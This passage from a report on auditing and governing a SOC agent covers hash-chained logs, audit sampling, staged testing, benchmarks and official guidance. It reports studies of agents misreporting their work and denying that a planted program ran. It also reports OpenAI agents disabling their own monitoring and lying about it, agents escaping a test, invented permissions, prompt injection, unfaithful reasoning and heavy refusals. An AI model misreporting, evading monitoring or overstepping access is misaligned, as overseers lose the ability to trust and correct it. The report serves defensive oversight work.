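Deleting entries from the end of the log is easier still. If the engineer deletes the third entry, the first two still match their hashes, and nothing in the log shows that a third existed. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested edits and deletions at ten positions in a log of 10,000 entries. The chain alone detected nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions, missing only the changes to the final entry. Sealing every batch of 100 entries under a further hash caught those as well.

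The hash chain also can't show that the log is complete. If the agent reaches the isolation tool without going through the gateway, the log will have no entry for that action, but its hashes will still be valid. Comparing the log with a list kept by another system can reveal the omission. If the endpoint product lists 121 isolations last quarter and the gateway's log lists 120, someone has to find the missing one.

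To guard against records being rewritten or cut off, the SOC could send its latest hash to internal audit, to be kept in storage that SOC staff cannot alter. An intruder could then falsify only the entries made since the last copy. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest sending a copy every 100 entries, which leaves 100 seconds of entries exposed if the agent makes one entry a second. The invented company's agent makes perhaps 250 entries a day, so 100 entries could take hours. The company should instead send the hash every minute, even when there are no new entries, so that a missing hash alerts internal audit to a possible problem.

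Bindschaedler and colleagues also tested publishing the hashes on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party controls, at a projected cost of $2.30 per 100,000 entries. They consider this worthwhile mainly for disputes between organisations that never agreed on a neutral record keeper. For internal audit, a hash chain in write-once storage is enough.

For agents that take high-impact actions, Kang and colleagues recommend sending audit records through a one-way channel, such as a data diode. An intruder who takes over the agent's machine then cannot erase records it has already sent, but can still send false ones or none at all. The sender receives no confirmation of delivery, so records need serial numbers, and someone on the receiving side has to check for gaps.

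### Evidence completeness

SecODD measures whether the evidence is there when an investigator needs it. Evidence completeness is the fraction of required items that are available at the time of the incident:

EC = required items available / required items

The default pass mark is 0.95. If the standard requires 20 items for each isolation, a record with 19 passes. The missing item could be the time of the alert, which other logs would supply, or the order that the gateway sent, without which nobody can establish what happened.

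Pooling items across records makes this worse. The company needs 2,000 items for 100 isolations. If a software fault leaves the approver's name out of every record, 1,900 items remain, so the company would score exactly 0.95 and pass, even though it couldn't show who approved any of the isolations.

The fraction also gives the company a reason to pad the list of required items. With fewer than 20 items, a single gap means failure, but with 40 the company can miss two and still pass. The fraction also counts items that are present but wrong. In Kang and colleagues' migration scenario, the evidence check passes even though they fault the infrastructure provider's delivery of logs in their review.

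Under a stricter rule, the company could fail any record that lacks the evidence the agent saw, the gateway's decision, the order, the versions, the approval or standing authority, or the effect. It could apply the 95% mark to everything else and report the score for each field so that systematic gaps are visible.

### Why the agent's report is not enough

An agent's report of its own work may be too inaccurate to serve as an audit record. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested the accuracy of such reports by asking agents built on 12 models to review sets of files, all small enough for the models to read in full. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent did not open every file, even though reading a single line counted as opening it. In 80.4% of those runs, the agent either claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap. Agents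 that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

These reviews covered code and documents, but a SOC investigation is similar work. An agent that writes "no related activity in the sign-in logs" may have searched only one day of them. The gateway's list of searches would show how much of the logs the agent searched.

Agents may report more accurately when something else can check them. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined failed customer-service tasks in which the agent's final message could be compared with a database. In the airline and retail tasks, agents wrongly claimed success in 45% to 47% of failures. In telecom tasks, where a simulated customer could check the result, the figure was 3%. The tasks also differed in other ways, so checking may not explain the whole gap.

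Agents' reports sometimes omit or misstate security problems. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) describes 62 trials in which an agent ran a planted program. The agents noted a risk at some point in 46 of the trials but mentioned the problem in only 13 final reports. Some of those 13 reports denied that the program had run, although independent system logs showed that it had.

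*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) describes two cases from OpenAI's own operations, which the company disclosed in October 2026. One agent switched off automatic alerts to the security team during a repair. Another removed a monitoring connection from a program it was moving, then falsely told the user it had not. Both agents had read routine instructions as permission. OpenAI suggested the behavior might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

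A SOC needs the same precautions whatever the explanation. The agent needs write access to its case notes, but not to the audit log or the software that feeds it. The copies sent to internal audit every minute would also show if the log had stopped receiving entries.

Long investigations add another source of error because a model can consider only a limited amount of text at once. An agent that reaches the limit writes a summary and continues from it. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) found that 1.2% to 2.4% of such summaries contained an invented restriction, and 0.1% to 1.3% contained an invented permission. The true rates could be higher, because the researchers examined only summaries that an automatic rule had flagged. The company's gateway would refuse an action based on an invented permission, but an investigator would still want to know where it came from. *Securing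 and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) therefore recommends recording which constraints each summary kept or dropped, with a link to the full transcript and its hash.

### Does a model's reasoning show what drove its decision?

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. If that text were faithful, meaning that it reflected what drove the answer, an investigator could read it to learn why the agent isolated workstation 2207.

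The usual test of whether a model's written reasoning discloses what influenced its answer is to add a hint to a question, such as a remark that the user favours answer B. If the model switches to B, researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. In a 2025 experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 models with downloadable weights and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. The measurement is uncertain, since three methods of classifying the same answers gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

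*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues, from tests on small models, that a model's reasoning can be faithful even if it doesn't mention a hint it was given. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's explanation helps others predict what it will do in a similar case. Explanations helped for all 18 models, achieving 11% to 37% of the possible improvement in accuracy. But 5% to 15% of explanations were so misleading that every predictor got the similar case wrong. GPT-5.2, for example, justified letting a car hit four men by a principle of not intervening, but intervened when the four were women.

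Newer models may be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reviews what the leading developers had disclosed by October 2026. OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in how well observers can monitor GPT-6 Astra through its reasoning, and the model can do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its predecessors, though still legible. In internal tests, Anthropic found less unfaithful reasoning in its more powerful models. No leading developer publishes a full set of faithfulness tests. An upgrade could therefore improve the agent's decisions while making its reasoning less useful as evidence.

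Researchers disagree about whether to store the agent's reasoning. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out because it varies between models, it raises privacy concerns, and the vendor's contract may forbid customers to log it. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) and Ezell and colleagues argue for keeping it. Young's results support keeping it, since a keyword search found the hint acknowledged in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. The company should store whatever reasoning its vendor supplies, label it as the agent's statement, and use it for leads.

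An investigator can follow up a lead by changing the evidence. For example, if the reasoning cites an unfamiliar internet address that the expenses form contacted, the investigator can run the case again with the address marked as known. If the agent still asks for isolation, the address probably was not the deciding factor.

### Replaying a decision

Such a test needs the original conditions, which Ezell and colleagues say include the model version, the runtime environment and settings such as the random seed. The search results must come from the record, because the live logs will have changed.

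Even then, an agent may act differently from one replay to the next. If it requests isolation in 14 of 20 replays, the investigator can estimate that it would do so about 70% of the time, with a plausible range from about 45% to 90%. The replays cannot show why the agent requested isolation that morning, and one replay that ends differently doesn't prove that the record is false.

If the vendor has retired the model, the company cannot replay the decision. Running the case on its successor helps determine whether the fault persists, but does not explain the original decision. The company should therefore replay serious incidents within days and keep the results. A company that runs a model with downloadable weights can keep the old version indefinitely.

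### Sensitive data, retention and storage

An audit record contains whatever the agent read, which can include passwords typed into command lines, private email subjects and the names of employees under suspicion. This makes the log itself a target, and more people may want access to it than to the original data.

Bindschaedler and colleagues keep only hashes and basic details in the chain and store the encrypted contents elsewhere. Each event has its own key, so an auditor who needs three events out of 1,000 receives three keys. The company can later delete contents by destroying keys, and the chain can still be verified. However, a master key for each batch can regenerate the individual keys, so deleting one event means replacing the master key and re-encrypting the rest of the batch. Whether destroying a key counts as deletion under privacy law depends on the jurisdiction.

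Storage costs little at this scale. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured 512 bytes per entry, so 250 entries a day come to about 32 megabytes in a working year. If the contents average five megabytes an alert, 11 alerts a day add about 14 gigabytes over the same period. The company already stores 20 gigabytes of other logs every day. Writing the entries also takes little time. According to *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, the delay comes mostly from scanning content and from checks that call a model.

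Privacy is therefore a better reason than cost for deleting records. The company could use these periods, subject to any legal minimum:

| Record | Kept for | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes, versions, orders and approvals | 3 years | Little personal data, and disputes can start late |
| Search results, prompts and reasoning | 1 year | Sensitive, but needed to explain a decision |
| Anything tied to an open incident or lawsuit | Until it closes | Deletion would destroy evidence |

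The record should hold copies of the search results, not just links to the SIEM. A link stops working when the SIEM deletes the log behind it, and a late-arriving log could change what the same search returns.

Vendors also hold some of the evidence and may delete it sooner. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that OpenAI and Anthropic offered approved customers contracts under which the vendor stored nothing. Such a contract protects privacy but leaves the company with the only copy. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* advises customers whose agents OpenAI has stopped to preserve request and response identifiers, tool calls and their own application records. It warns that an action may have finished before the monitoring detected it, so the customer's records have to show what took effect. The company's right to see the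 vendor's logs depends on its contract.

### Who audits, how often and by what sample

The SOC manager should not audit the agent, because the audit may reveal problems in how the SOC runs the agent. Internal audit is independent but may not recognise a bad investigation, so it should borrow an analyst who did not handle the cases being audited.

| Check | Who | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Recalculate the hashes and compare the log with the endpoint product's list | Software that internal audit controls | Daily |
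| Read a sample of cases | Internal audit and the borrowed analyst | Quarterly |
| Test the whole arrangement, including internal audit's part | An outside firm that does not sell the agent | Yearly |

Bilal and colleagues link each level of autonomy to its own audit requirements, so isolations should get more attention than log searches. The auditors should read every case in which the agent breached a limit or somebody stopped it, and a random sample of the rest. If a share q of the records is faulty, the chance that a random sample of n contains none of them is about

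(1 − q)ⁿ

If 5% of records have a fault, a random sample of 60 has about a 5% chance (0.95⁶⁰) of missing it. If only 1% have the fault, the chance of missing it rises to 55%. Reading 60 records each quarter takes 15 hours at 15 minutes a record. Random samples are good for finding common faults, but auditors need the daily checks and the targeted reading to find rare ones.

The sample can also miss a fault that occurs only at night. If 12 of the 60 records come from night shifts and 5% of night records are faulty, the chance of missing it is 54%. The auditors should draw a separate sample of night records.

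Auditors should also choose the cases themselves, after the quarter has ended. They should draw them from the endpoint product's list of isolations and the SIEM's list of alerts, because a sample from the agent's own log would miss any action the log left out.

An AI could read all of the quarter's 700 or so cases, but it would make a poor sole auditor, because any instructions an attacker hid in the logs would reach it too. Models can also accept false claims too readily. Advani asked five of them to tell false claims of success from real ones, and none scored above 0.65 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. A simple word-counting program scored 0.83. Newer models may do better, but the company should first use ordinary code to check each claim against the systems it concerns, then have the AI review the rest.

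## Testing before production and changes to authority afterwards

Before launch, the invented company has to rely on tests for evidence of how well the agent performs, because it won't have an audit log to judge by until the agent is running.

### Five stages of evidence

De La Cruz and colleagues propose five stages of testing for an AI that searches security logs. They leave the isolation of machines to separate governance, but the same order of stages works for an agent that isolates them.

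| Stage | What the company does | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component tests | Sends the gateway forbidden requests and gives the agent invented alerts | The controls refuse what they should | Whether the agent judges real alerts well |
| Replay of past incidents | Runs closed cases through the agent | Whether it finds the evidence that analysts found | How it handles attacks that nobody detected |
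| Attack exercise | Has testers attack the network, with harmless decoys | Whether detection, judgement and containment work together | How often real attacks resemble the exercise |
| Shadow mode | Runs the agent on live alerts and discards its orders | Error rates on the company's own mix of alerts | The effects of the isolations |
| Limited production | Lets the agent isolate machines within tight limits | Lost work, reconnection times and complaints | Rare failures, and effects outside the limits |

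Passing one stage of testing justifies little more than moving to the next. De La Cruz and colleagues treat a pass in the component tests as evidence that the system is ready for a controlled pilot, not that it works in a SOC. However good the scores, they would halt a rollout over excessive privileges, missing audit logs or unstable costs. They would also halt it if the system could change live systems, but the company's agent needs that ability to isolate anything, so the company has to replace that condition with its gateway and caps.

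A replay has to hide everything that reached the logs after the original decision, or the agent will have evidence that the analysts lacked. An exercise can expose faults in how components work together, even when each works on its own. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes an exercise in which an analyst agent correctly identified the compromised gateway, but the lead agent had already contained a different one and would not change the target, so the final record still named the wrong machine.

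The agent's results also need to be compared with those of the alternatives. De La Cruz and colleagues would compare their system with analysts working by hand, a fixed library of approved queries and the same AI without controls. For isolation, the obvious comparison is the playbook that isolates a workstation on every alert. On the earlier figures, the agent saves $18,400 a working day compared with leaving every alert to analysts, but the playbook would save $15,800, so the agent adds only $2,600. A vendor's demonstration that compares its agent only with analysts will greatly overstate the agent's value.

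### What shadow mode can and cannot settle

In shadow mode, the gateway records each isolation request from the agent and then discards it. Analysts decide every alert without seeing the agent's verdict, because Bono's trial showed how strongly a wrong verdict can mislead them.

Four weeks should produce about 40 requests. If 20 are wrong, the true share of wrong requests is probably between 34% and 66%. This estimate is rough, but four weeks are enough to determine whether isolating workstations saves money, because it does unless more than 98% of the isolations are wrong.

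The miss rate takes longer to verify. The company expects the agent to miss 5% of attacks and tolerates up to 10%. If the agent misses three of 62 attacks in a quarter, its true miss rate could still be as high as 12%. After two such quarters, with six misses in 124 attacks, the upper limit falls to about 9%, which is within the tolerance.

Six months of shadow mode would cost more than $2 million, though, because the agent's orders are not carried out and real attacks continue until analysts respond. Letting the agent act with approval costs only about $1,100 a day more than letting it act alone, if analysts answer within four minutes. The company should therefore leave shadow mode after four weeks and gather the rest of its evidence while a person approves each isolation.

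Shadow mode doesn't show the effects of the agent's actions. No machine is disconnected, so the team doesn't discover that reconnecting one takes six hours instead of four, or that one clerk's workstation runs the month-end invoices. The team also doesn't see how attackers react to being cut off. And because the attack continues after the agent would have stopped it, some later alerts in the shadow log would not have occurred in production.

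Limited production fills part of this gap, but the company must choose the limits carefully. If it restricts the agent to 200 workstations, it will see only about five isolations a quarter. Covering every ordinary workstation during office hours, when the help desk is open, would produce far more evidence at little extra risk. The company can also isolate a few volunteers' machines and time the recovery.

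### SecODD's seven conditions as a readiness check

Kang and colleagues require their seven due-care conditions only for agents that take high-impact actions, but the list is a useful readiness check for the company's agent too.

| Condition | Requirement | What the company could show |
|---|---|---|
| Declared domain | A versioned operating domain and a list of forbidden actions | The current action boundary |
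| Human involvement | Advance authorisation and timely review of high-impact actions | Approval logs, by day and by night |
| Independent evaluation | Results from simulated attacks and shadow mode, within the declared domain | Test reports that internal audit has checked |
| Tamper-evident logging | Inputs, versions, scores, commands, overrides and update status | The hash-chained log |
| Update integrity | Safety-critical updates installed by the vendor's deadline | The date of each update |
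| Working override | Several override channels, and regular rehearsals of overrides and rollbacks | Results of the latest drills |
| Incident reporting | Reports to a registry after 24 hours, 72 hours and 30 days | A tested procedure, and the name of the registry if its sector has one |

A deployment qualifies only if it meets every condition. The company would currently fail the second condition, because its slowest approvals at night take far longer than 15 minutes.

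Meeting all seven conditions gives no legal immunity. It also does not show that the agent performs well, because none of the conditions sets a maximum error rate. An agent could fail most of its simulated attacks, and the company would still have the required test results. The company should therefore use its own tolerances as pass marks for the third condition.

### How well AI does on SOC benchmarks

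Scores on published benchmarks range from under 4% to over 90%, largely because the tasks differ so much.

Triage of ready-made alerts is among the easier tasks. Jajodia and colleagues tested four models on two sets of alerts, and GPT-5 was nearly perfect at recognising false alarms. But half of the 100 alerts in one set were real attacks, a far higher share than a SOC receives. The other set contained only five attacks, so a model that caught all five could still miss up to 45% of such attacks.

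Models also score highly on questions about a known incident. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, tested models on 31 questions from a public competition run by the software company Splunk. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.9% of the points when it could search the logs. It still earned 50.0% without them, probably in part because the answers had appeared in its training data. Claude Fable 5 earned 88.4% with the logs and 14.6% without them, so its 88.4% is better evidence of skill at investigation than Opus 4.8's 93.9%.

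Agents do worse when they have to find the attack themselves. *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) gave five models between 75,000 and 135,000 raw Windows log records and no hints. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, flagged 3.8% of the malicious events. To pass, a model had to flag at least half of the malicious events for every attacker tactic. Opus 4.6 reached that level for five of 13 tactics, and the other models reached it for none. MSSP Alert's *New Simbian Benchmark Shows Cyber Defense Limits of AI Models* reports an average of 46% for Opus 4.6, evidently on a different measure. The benchmark comes from Simbian, a security vendor that Kumar runs.

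Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in *APTInvestBench*. They rebuilt 56 attacks from published reports and hid them among 16.4 million log records, then used ten of the attacks to compare 11 models. Each agent started with three leads, only one of which came from the attack, and had to cite records that proved what the attacker did. GPT-6 Astra, the best model, retrieved enough evidence to prove 75.5% of the attacker's provable actions but cited enough to prove only 48.2%. The averages were 44.3% and 25.0%. An analyst who reads only the agent's report will therefore miss a good deal of what the agent found.

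*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) describes the test closest to the company's plan. It simulates an attacker moving from a phishing email towards stealing data while the agent investigates. The agent can contain the attack by isolating machines, blocking domains and resetting accounts. Barnes ran each model through 40 episodes.

| Model | Episodes with at least one wrong containment | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
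| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45% | 2.37 |
| Gemini 3 | 57.5% | 2.61 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 65% | 3.45 |
| GPT-5.2 | 82.5% | 3.07 |

All four models identified the real threat whenever they acted, but often acted against harmless targets too. The most cautious model got the lowest overall score because the scoring limited the penalty for wrong containments and did not penalize failures to contain an attack. A buyer who looked only at the overall score would have chosen DeepSeek 3.2. Hidden instructions that suited the case influenced the agents' actions in 15% to 25% of episodes.

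Some of these results are probably out of date. On Wang and colleagues' cases, the share of actions backed by enough evidence rose from 57.9% for GPT-5.5 to 70.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 75.5% for GPT-6 Astra. The models that Barnes and Chona and colleagues tested are older than all three, so the reported failure rates are probably higher than current models' would be. Measuring the difference would require rerunning the tests.

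Rearranging an agent's work can also improve its performance, without a newer model. Tsegai and colleagues achieved their large cut in missed attacks this way, using GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. A small open model, Qwen3.5 9B, performed almost as well in the same arrangement.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) measured how much a Dropzone AI product helped analysts. Those who used it finished simulated investigations 45% to 61% faster and were 22% to 29% more accurate. These results support giving analysts an AI assistant, but they don't show whether the assistant should be allowed to act alone.

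### From a benchmark to one company's network

A benchmark also uses logs other than the company's own, and an agent cannot make up for evidence that the company never collected. Wang and colleagues measured the effect of missing records by removing some from a set of logs. The full set contained enough evidence to prove 97.3% of the attackers' actions, compared with 85.3% for endpoint records alone and 37.3% for network records alone.

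Agents also investigate differently when the logs change. Wang and colleagues looked at actions that an agent could prove with either the full logs or endpoint records alone. The agents' reports proved 27.5% of these actions with the full logs and 25.9% with endpoint records. More than a third of the actions proved with the full logs were not proved with endpoint records, but the totals were similar because the agents proved other actions instead. In one case, the agent tried to search a web log that no longer existed and never found the proof, although the proof was still in the endpoint records.

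A company can use a good benchmark score to help decide which products to try, but not to find out which attacks the agent will miss on its own network. For that, it needs its own test set, built from closed incidents, attack exercises and harmless activity such as software updates. It should repeat the tests whenever it adds or drops a log source or shortens how long it keeps the records.

### How much a clean record proves

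Suppose the agent has isolated 40 machines without a single mistake. If its true error rate is e and the cases are independent, the chance of such a record is

(1 − e)⁴⁰

At an error rate of 7.2%, this comes to 5%. An agent that is wrong about 7% of the time would therefore still produce a clean record once in 20 attempts, and at 95% confidence the company cannot rule that rate out. For n clean cases, the highest error rate that remains plausible is

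1 − 0.05^(1/n)

or roughly 3/n when n is large. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 clean cases. A single error among the 40 would raise the upper limit from 7% to about 11%.

The Security Autonomy Matrix includes a sample rule for isolating machines. After a quarter of accurate isolations, the agent may earn the right to isolate up to five workstations per incident without approval. Two false isolations in a quarter are a reason to withhold that right or take it away. The rule does not set a minimum number of cases. An agent with a 5% error rate has a 13% chance of making 40 isolations without an error, but a 77% chance of making five without one. If a company runs ten such agents and each makes 40 isolations in a quarter, there is about a 75% chance that at least one will make no errors and could gain authority through luck.

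At the invented company, the rule would have the opposite problem. The agent's workstation isolations save money even though about half are likely to be wrong, at a rate of one false isolation a day. The agent would therefore never have a clean quarter, and it would reach two false isolations in about two days.

A better rule starts from the error rate that the company can afford:

| Authority under consideration | Highest affordable error rate | Clean cases needed |
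|---|---|---|
| Isolate the payment server by day | 40% | 6 |
| An action with a 5% limit | 5% | 59 |
| An action with a 1% limit | 1% | 299 |
| Close alerts that nobody has seen | 0.02% | About 15,000 |

The first and last rates come from the earlier cost estimates. Six correct requests would show that isolating the payment server pays off on average, but a single mistake costs $150,000 and the board requires a person's approval anyway. Testing the agent on 15,000 alert closures would take nearly seven years at nine a day, and an analyst would have to investigate every one in full. No realistic trial at a company this size can therefore justify letting the agent close alerts without an analyst seeing them.

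### Repeated cases, rare events and attackers who adapt

The calculation assumes that the cases are independent, and they often aren't. If the 40 isolations came from eight incidents, with five workstations in each, the agent may have made only eight separate judgements. Eight cases without an error are consistent with an error rate as high as 31%. The company should therefore count incidents instead of machines, and treat repeated alerts from one rule and one cause as a single case. Only two of the attack alerts in Tsegai and colleagues' test involved an intruder gaining higher privileges, so the low miss rate is almost no evidence about that kind of attack.

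Some dangerous conditions may not arise during the trial. A fault that occurs once a year on average has a 78% chance of not occurring in a given quarter. The company can find it faster by creating the condition in an exercise, for example by delaying the sign-in logs or setting a test server's clock wrong.

Attackers will also change their methods once they know how the agent behaves. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (2026) examines a simulated network-defence benchmark in which scores closer to zero are better. One defender averaged −187 against the standard attacker and −1,116 against another. A SOC's record is similarly limited because it covers only the attackers the SOC has faced. At least one exercise a year should use testers who know the agent's thresholds and caps and try both to evade it and to provoke wrong isolations.

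### Promotion, demotion and expiry

Each increase in the agent's authority should cover one action on one group of machines. Good performance on workstations is weak evidence for letting the agent isolate test servers, which run different software and have different users. Only the CISO may widen the agent's authority, and the CISO should judge the agent by whether later evidence showed its requests were right, not by how often analysts approved them.

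Demotion needs less evidence, because having people approve each workstation isolation for a few weeks is a small burden. But the company should expect some unwarranted demotions. It tolerates 75 wrong isolations a quarter and expects about 62, so chance alone would push an unchanged agent over the limit in about one quarter in 20.

The quarterly limit is also slow to catch a change. If the agent's wrong isolations doubled from the normal five a week, the count would take more than seven weeks to reach the limit of 75. A weekly alarm set at 11 would usually catch the change within two or three weeks and would go off by chance less than once a year.

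Triggers such as these work only if someone has anticipated the problem, so the Security Autonomy Matrix also gives every grant of authority an expiry date. If a grant expires, the agent needs a person's approval for every action it could previously take alone, until someone renews the grant. Actions that already needed approval continue as before. The person accountable for the agent has to base the renewal on the agent's recent record.

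Requiring approval again once the AI's authority expires is meant to prompt a renewal, but doing this for log searches could do harm, because hundreds of extra approvals a day would teach analysts to click without reading. It would be better for isolation to require approval from the expiry date, and for searches to continue without it for another 30 days while the gateway sends the CISO daily reminders. Authority for isolation could expire every six months, and authority for searches every year. The gateway should store these dates so that the fallback to approval takes effect even if everyone forgets.

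Changing the written record has no effect until someone changes the software. The company should track:

- the number of expired grants, and how long each has been overdue
- the share of renewals for which nobody recorded any evidence
- the time from a trigger to the decision, and from the decision to the new setting
- the number of permissions that differ from the record, and for how many days

The last measure is drift. If R is the set of actions in the record and A the set that the software allows, then

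A − R

is the authority that nobody approved. An engineer might let the agent quarantine files during an outbreak, for instance, and forget to remove the permission afterwards. A nightly script can compare the settings with the record. The SOC should also send a few forbidden requests about test machines, because a setting can look correct and still not work.

### When the model changes

All this evidence concerns a particular version of the agent, which is why a change of model reopens the decision about its authority.

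Kassianik and colleagues found that a model's scores can change greatly while its name stays the same. They ran three OpenAI models twice on the Splunk questions, the second time on 23 July 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 91.4% to 78.8%, Terra from 92.1% to 77.9% and Luna from 83.7% to 71.2%. Their account had passed an OpenAI verification check between the runs, and other conditions may have changed, so they do not attribute the drop to any one cause. On a set of hacking challenges, Sol rose from 9.4% to 87.2%, because it had refused about nine in ten attempts in the first run. A SOC should therefore test for refusals as well as errors, since an agent that refuses to examine malware is of little use during an attack.

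Changing an agent's instructions or design can matter as much as changing its model. In Tsegai and colleagues' study, one agent reviewed its own verdicts before finishing, which corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong. An engineer might add such a step thinking it harmless, so the company's standard should require a new test for it too.

When the vendor gives notice of a new model, the company can run it in shadow mode alongside the old one on live alerts. Analysts then mainly need to study the alerts on which the two disagree. If the models agree on 95% of alerts, ten working days at 11 alerts a day would produce about six disagreements. Analysts should also check a few of the other alerts, since both models can make the same mistake.

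The model may change without notice, so its name in the audit record does not guarantee that it is the same model the company tested. The company should therefore give the agent the same 50 private test cases every night and discard any isolation orders that result. If the agent normally gets 45 right, an alarm set at 39 or fewer would go off by chance on about one night in 100. If accuracy fell from 90% to 78%, the alarm would go off on slightly more than half of nights. After an alarm, the gateway would require approval for every isolation until the company had retested the agent.

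## What official guidance and law require

The invented company based its agent's limits on its own costs and test results. Governments and standards bodies have addressed many of the same questions, and some of their answers are law. But most documents about AI agents are voluntary, and most of the laws cover other uses of AI or security in general.

### The six-agency guidance

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published on 1 May 2026, is the fullest official advice on AI agents. It was written by the Australian Cyber Security Centre, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and National Security Agency (NSA), and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It has no legal force and carries a disclaimer that it should not be treated as legal advice. A court or insurer could still use it as evidence of what a careful organisation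 does.

The guidance sorts the risks of agents into five categories, all of which could affect the company's agent.

| Risk category | What goes wrong | How it could happen at the invented company |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | The agent has more access than its task needs | Its account can isolate all 5,300 machines |
| Design and configuration | Permissions are out of date or systems are poorly separated | The gateway checks permissions only when the agent starts |
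| Behaviour | The agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended | It isolates a machine just to stop a recurring alert |
| Structural | One component's error spreads to others | It acts on a finding that another agent invented |
| Accountability | Nobody can trace the cause of an action | Long, repetitive logs hide the step that mattered |

In one of the agencies' examples, which is close to security work, an agent that installs software patches has permission to change any file on the company's devices. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and it does both. The agencies therefore advise holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

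They also advise requiring human approval before agents take high-impact actions, such as system resets, outgoing network traffic and the deletion of critical records. They suggest having several agents jointly approve moderate-stakes actions, and adding a person's approval when the stakes are high. Agents built on the same model can make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

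The agencies recommend logging tool calls, decisions, changes of privilege and the agent's internal reasoning, and preventing agents from writing to the logs. They also recommend comparing the agent's reports with system logs. Agents should be given more access and independence in phases, according to the agencies, with continuous evaluation to decide when to expand or reduce them. The company's plans follow all of this advice. But the guidance does not specify how many cases a phase needs or what error rate justifies moving to the next, so the company still has to work those out itself.

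The agencies recommend that agents "fail safe", which means stopping and asking a person when a situation is uncertain. This advice fits a SOC badly. Stopping is usually harmless for an agent that approves invoices, but an agent that stops when it faces a possible intruder leaves the intruder connected. On a workstation, that costs the company far more on average than isolating the machine needlessly. The company should record its reasons wherever it departs from this advice.

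### Low-risk tasks only?

The May guidance also tells organisations to "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks." On 24 July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the parent agency of the Australian Cyber Security Centre, issued a statement about the OpenAI agents that had broken out of a test and into Hugging Face. The statement nevertheless described agentic AI as a potentially "powerful force multiplier for cyber defenders".

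Taken literally, the sentence in the May guidance would rule out almost every SOC agent, because even one that only reads logs will see passwords and other sensitive data. But the same guidance explains how to approve high-impact actions, advice that would be pointless if agents did only low-risk work. Its conclusion also presents this caution as a response to the current state of security practices, evaluation methods and standards.

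The July statement is easier to apply. It advises organisations to begin with lower-risk uses and to widen an agent's autonomy, privileges and scope as assurance improves. It also refers readers to the May guidance, so the Australian agency evidently sees no conflict between them. The two documents are consistent only if the low-risk rule is a starting point rather than a permanent limit. That reading is more plausible, but only the Australian agency made the July statement, and the other five agencies may be more cautious.

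For the company, isolating one ordinary workstation is low-risk under either reading, because the caps limit the loss from a single fault to about $8,000. Isolating a server with a person's approval fits the July statement, but it fits the May sentence only if approval is enough to make the task low-risk. Neither document settles how a defensive agent should handle sensitive logs. The company can reduce that problem by hiding email contents and masking passwords before passing the logs to the agent.

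### The "Defend" part of NIST's profile

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework is a voluntary list of outcomes that a security programme should achieve. The draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) goes through the framework's 106 detailed outcomes and adds advice about AI. It has three parts: "Secure" covers protecting AI systems, "Thwart" covers resisting attackers who use AI, and "Defend", the most relevant part for a SOC agent, covers using AI for defence.

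Each entry has a proposed priority of 1 (high), 2 (moderate) or 3 (foundational). These "Defend" entries bear most directly on the company's standard:

| Entry | Advice | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership (GV.RR-01) | Identify the leaders who approve and oversee AI-driven defence actions and policies | 1 |
| Responsibility (GV.RR-02) | Assign responsibility for AI-driven actions such as automated blocking | 1 |
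| Policy (GV.PO-01) | Set rules for guardrails, transparency and human validation | 1 |
| Incident triage (RS.MA-02) | Have people review and validate the response | 1 |
| Risk appetite (GV.RM-02) | Include AI-specific risks in appetite and tolerance statements | 2 |
| Performance (GV.OV-03) | Measure precision, recall and how often people override the AI | 2 |
| Recovery (RS.MA-05) | Define what triggers the rollback of an AI component | 2 |
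| Records (RS.AN-07) | Preserve logs, inputs, outputs and decision chains | 2 |
| Containment (RS.MI-01) | Be able to disable a compromised agent's autonomy or privileges quickly | 3 |

The entries on ownership are concrete enough to audit. For example, an auditor can ask which leader approved automatic isolation, and the company would name the CISO. The entries on approval are vaguer. They call for human review but don't specify how long the reviewer has, what the screen should show, or what happens if nobody answers. Another entry recommends confidence thresholds that indicate when an output is reliable enough to act on, but gives no figures.

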